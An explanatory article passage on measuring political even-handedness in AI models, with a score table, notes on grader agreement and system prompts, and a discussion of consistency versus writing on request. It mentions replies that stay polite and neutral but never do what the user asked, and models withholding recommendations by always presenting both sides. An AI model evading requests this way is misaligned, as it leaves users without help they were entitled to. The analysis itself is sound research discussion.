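| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
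| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The comparison is imperfect because Claude, Grok and Llama had their usual system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. The choice of grader also matters, at least for Llama. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, as a second grader, sometimes accepted a pair in which one reply was polite and neutral but never did what the user had asked. Overall, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 92 percent of individual even-handedness judgements, while human graders in a similar test agreed on 85 percent.

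Newer Claude models scored about the same. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95 percent for Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Sonnet 4.6.

Neither company has shown how much of its result comes from training, because neither published scores for the same model with and without that training. Anthropic reports that system prompts can noticeably affect even-handedness. Polarization Research Lab found that simply instructing models to be neutral reduced the left-leaning slant that people perceived, especially among Republicans.

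A model can also be highly even-handed without holding consistent opinions. A model that writes equally good essays for and against sweatshops would do well on Anthropic's test. VAL-Bench prompts a model to explain why it believes each side, so two such essays would get the lowest score there for contradicting each other. Both judgements can be right, because an essay written on request isn't presented as the model's own view, while an explanation of what the model believes at least appears to be sincere.

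### The cost of never varying

A developer could remove many contradictions by rewarding a model for giving the same stance in every context, but users often need it to express other views. A landlord may want a speech for a council hearing, and a tenant may want to know what the landlord will argue. A translator may need an editorial that sounds like the Turkish press. In its guidelines, Anthropic asks Claude to describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise, which requires the many voices the model learned in pretraining.

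Yang tried using prompts to steer reward models' scores towards the preferences of particular groups and found no evidence that this overcame the models' existing biases. If a reward model keeps giving higher scores to one outlook when the user has asked for another, training with it could make the assistant worse at representing the outlook the user asked for.

Always presenting both sides keeps a model from openly reversing its position, but it withholds a recommendation from users who want one. It also doesn't guarantee equal treatment, since a model can write a more thorough paragraph for one side than for the other.

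A more selective approach would reward different behaviour for different requests. If the landlord asks for a speech against rent control, the assistant would write it as persuasively as it would write the tenant's. If he asks what the city should do, the assistant would not let his ownership of two flats affect its recommendation. The training data would need separate labels for these cases, and some requests are hard to classify. Someone who asks for "a short article on rent control for our landlords' newsletter" may want advocacy or a fair summary.
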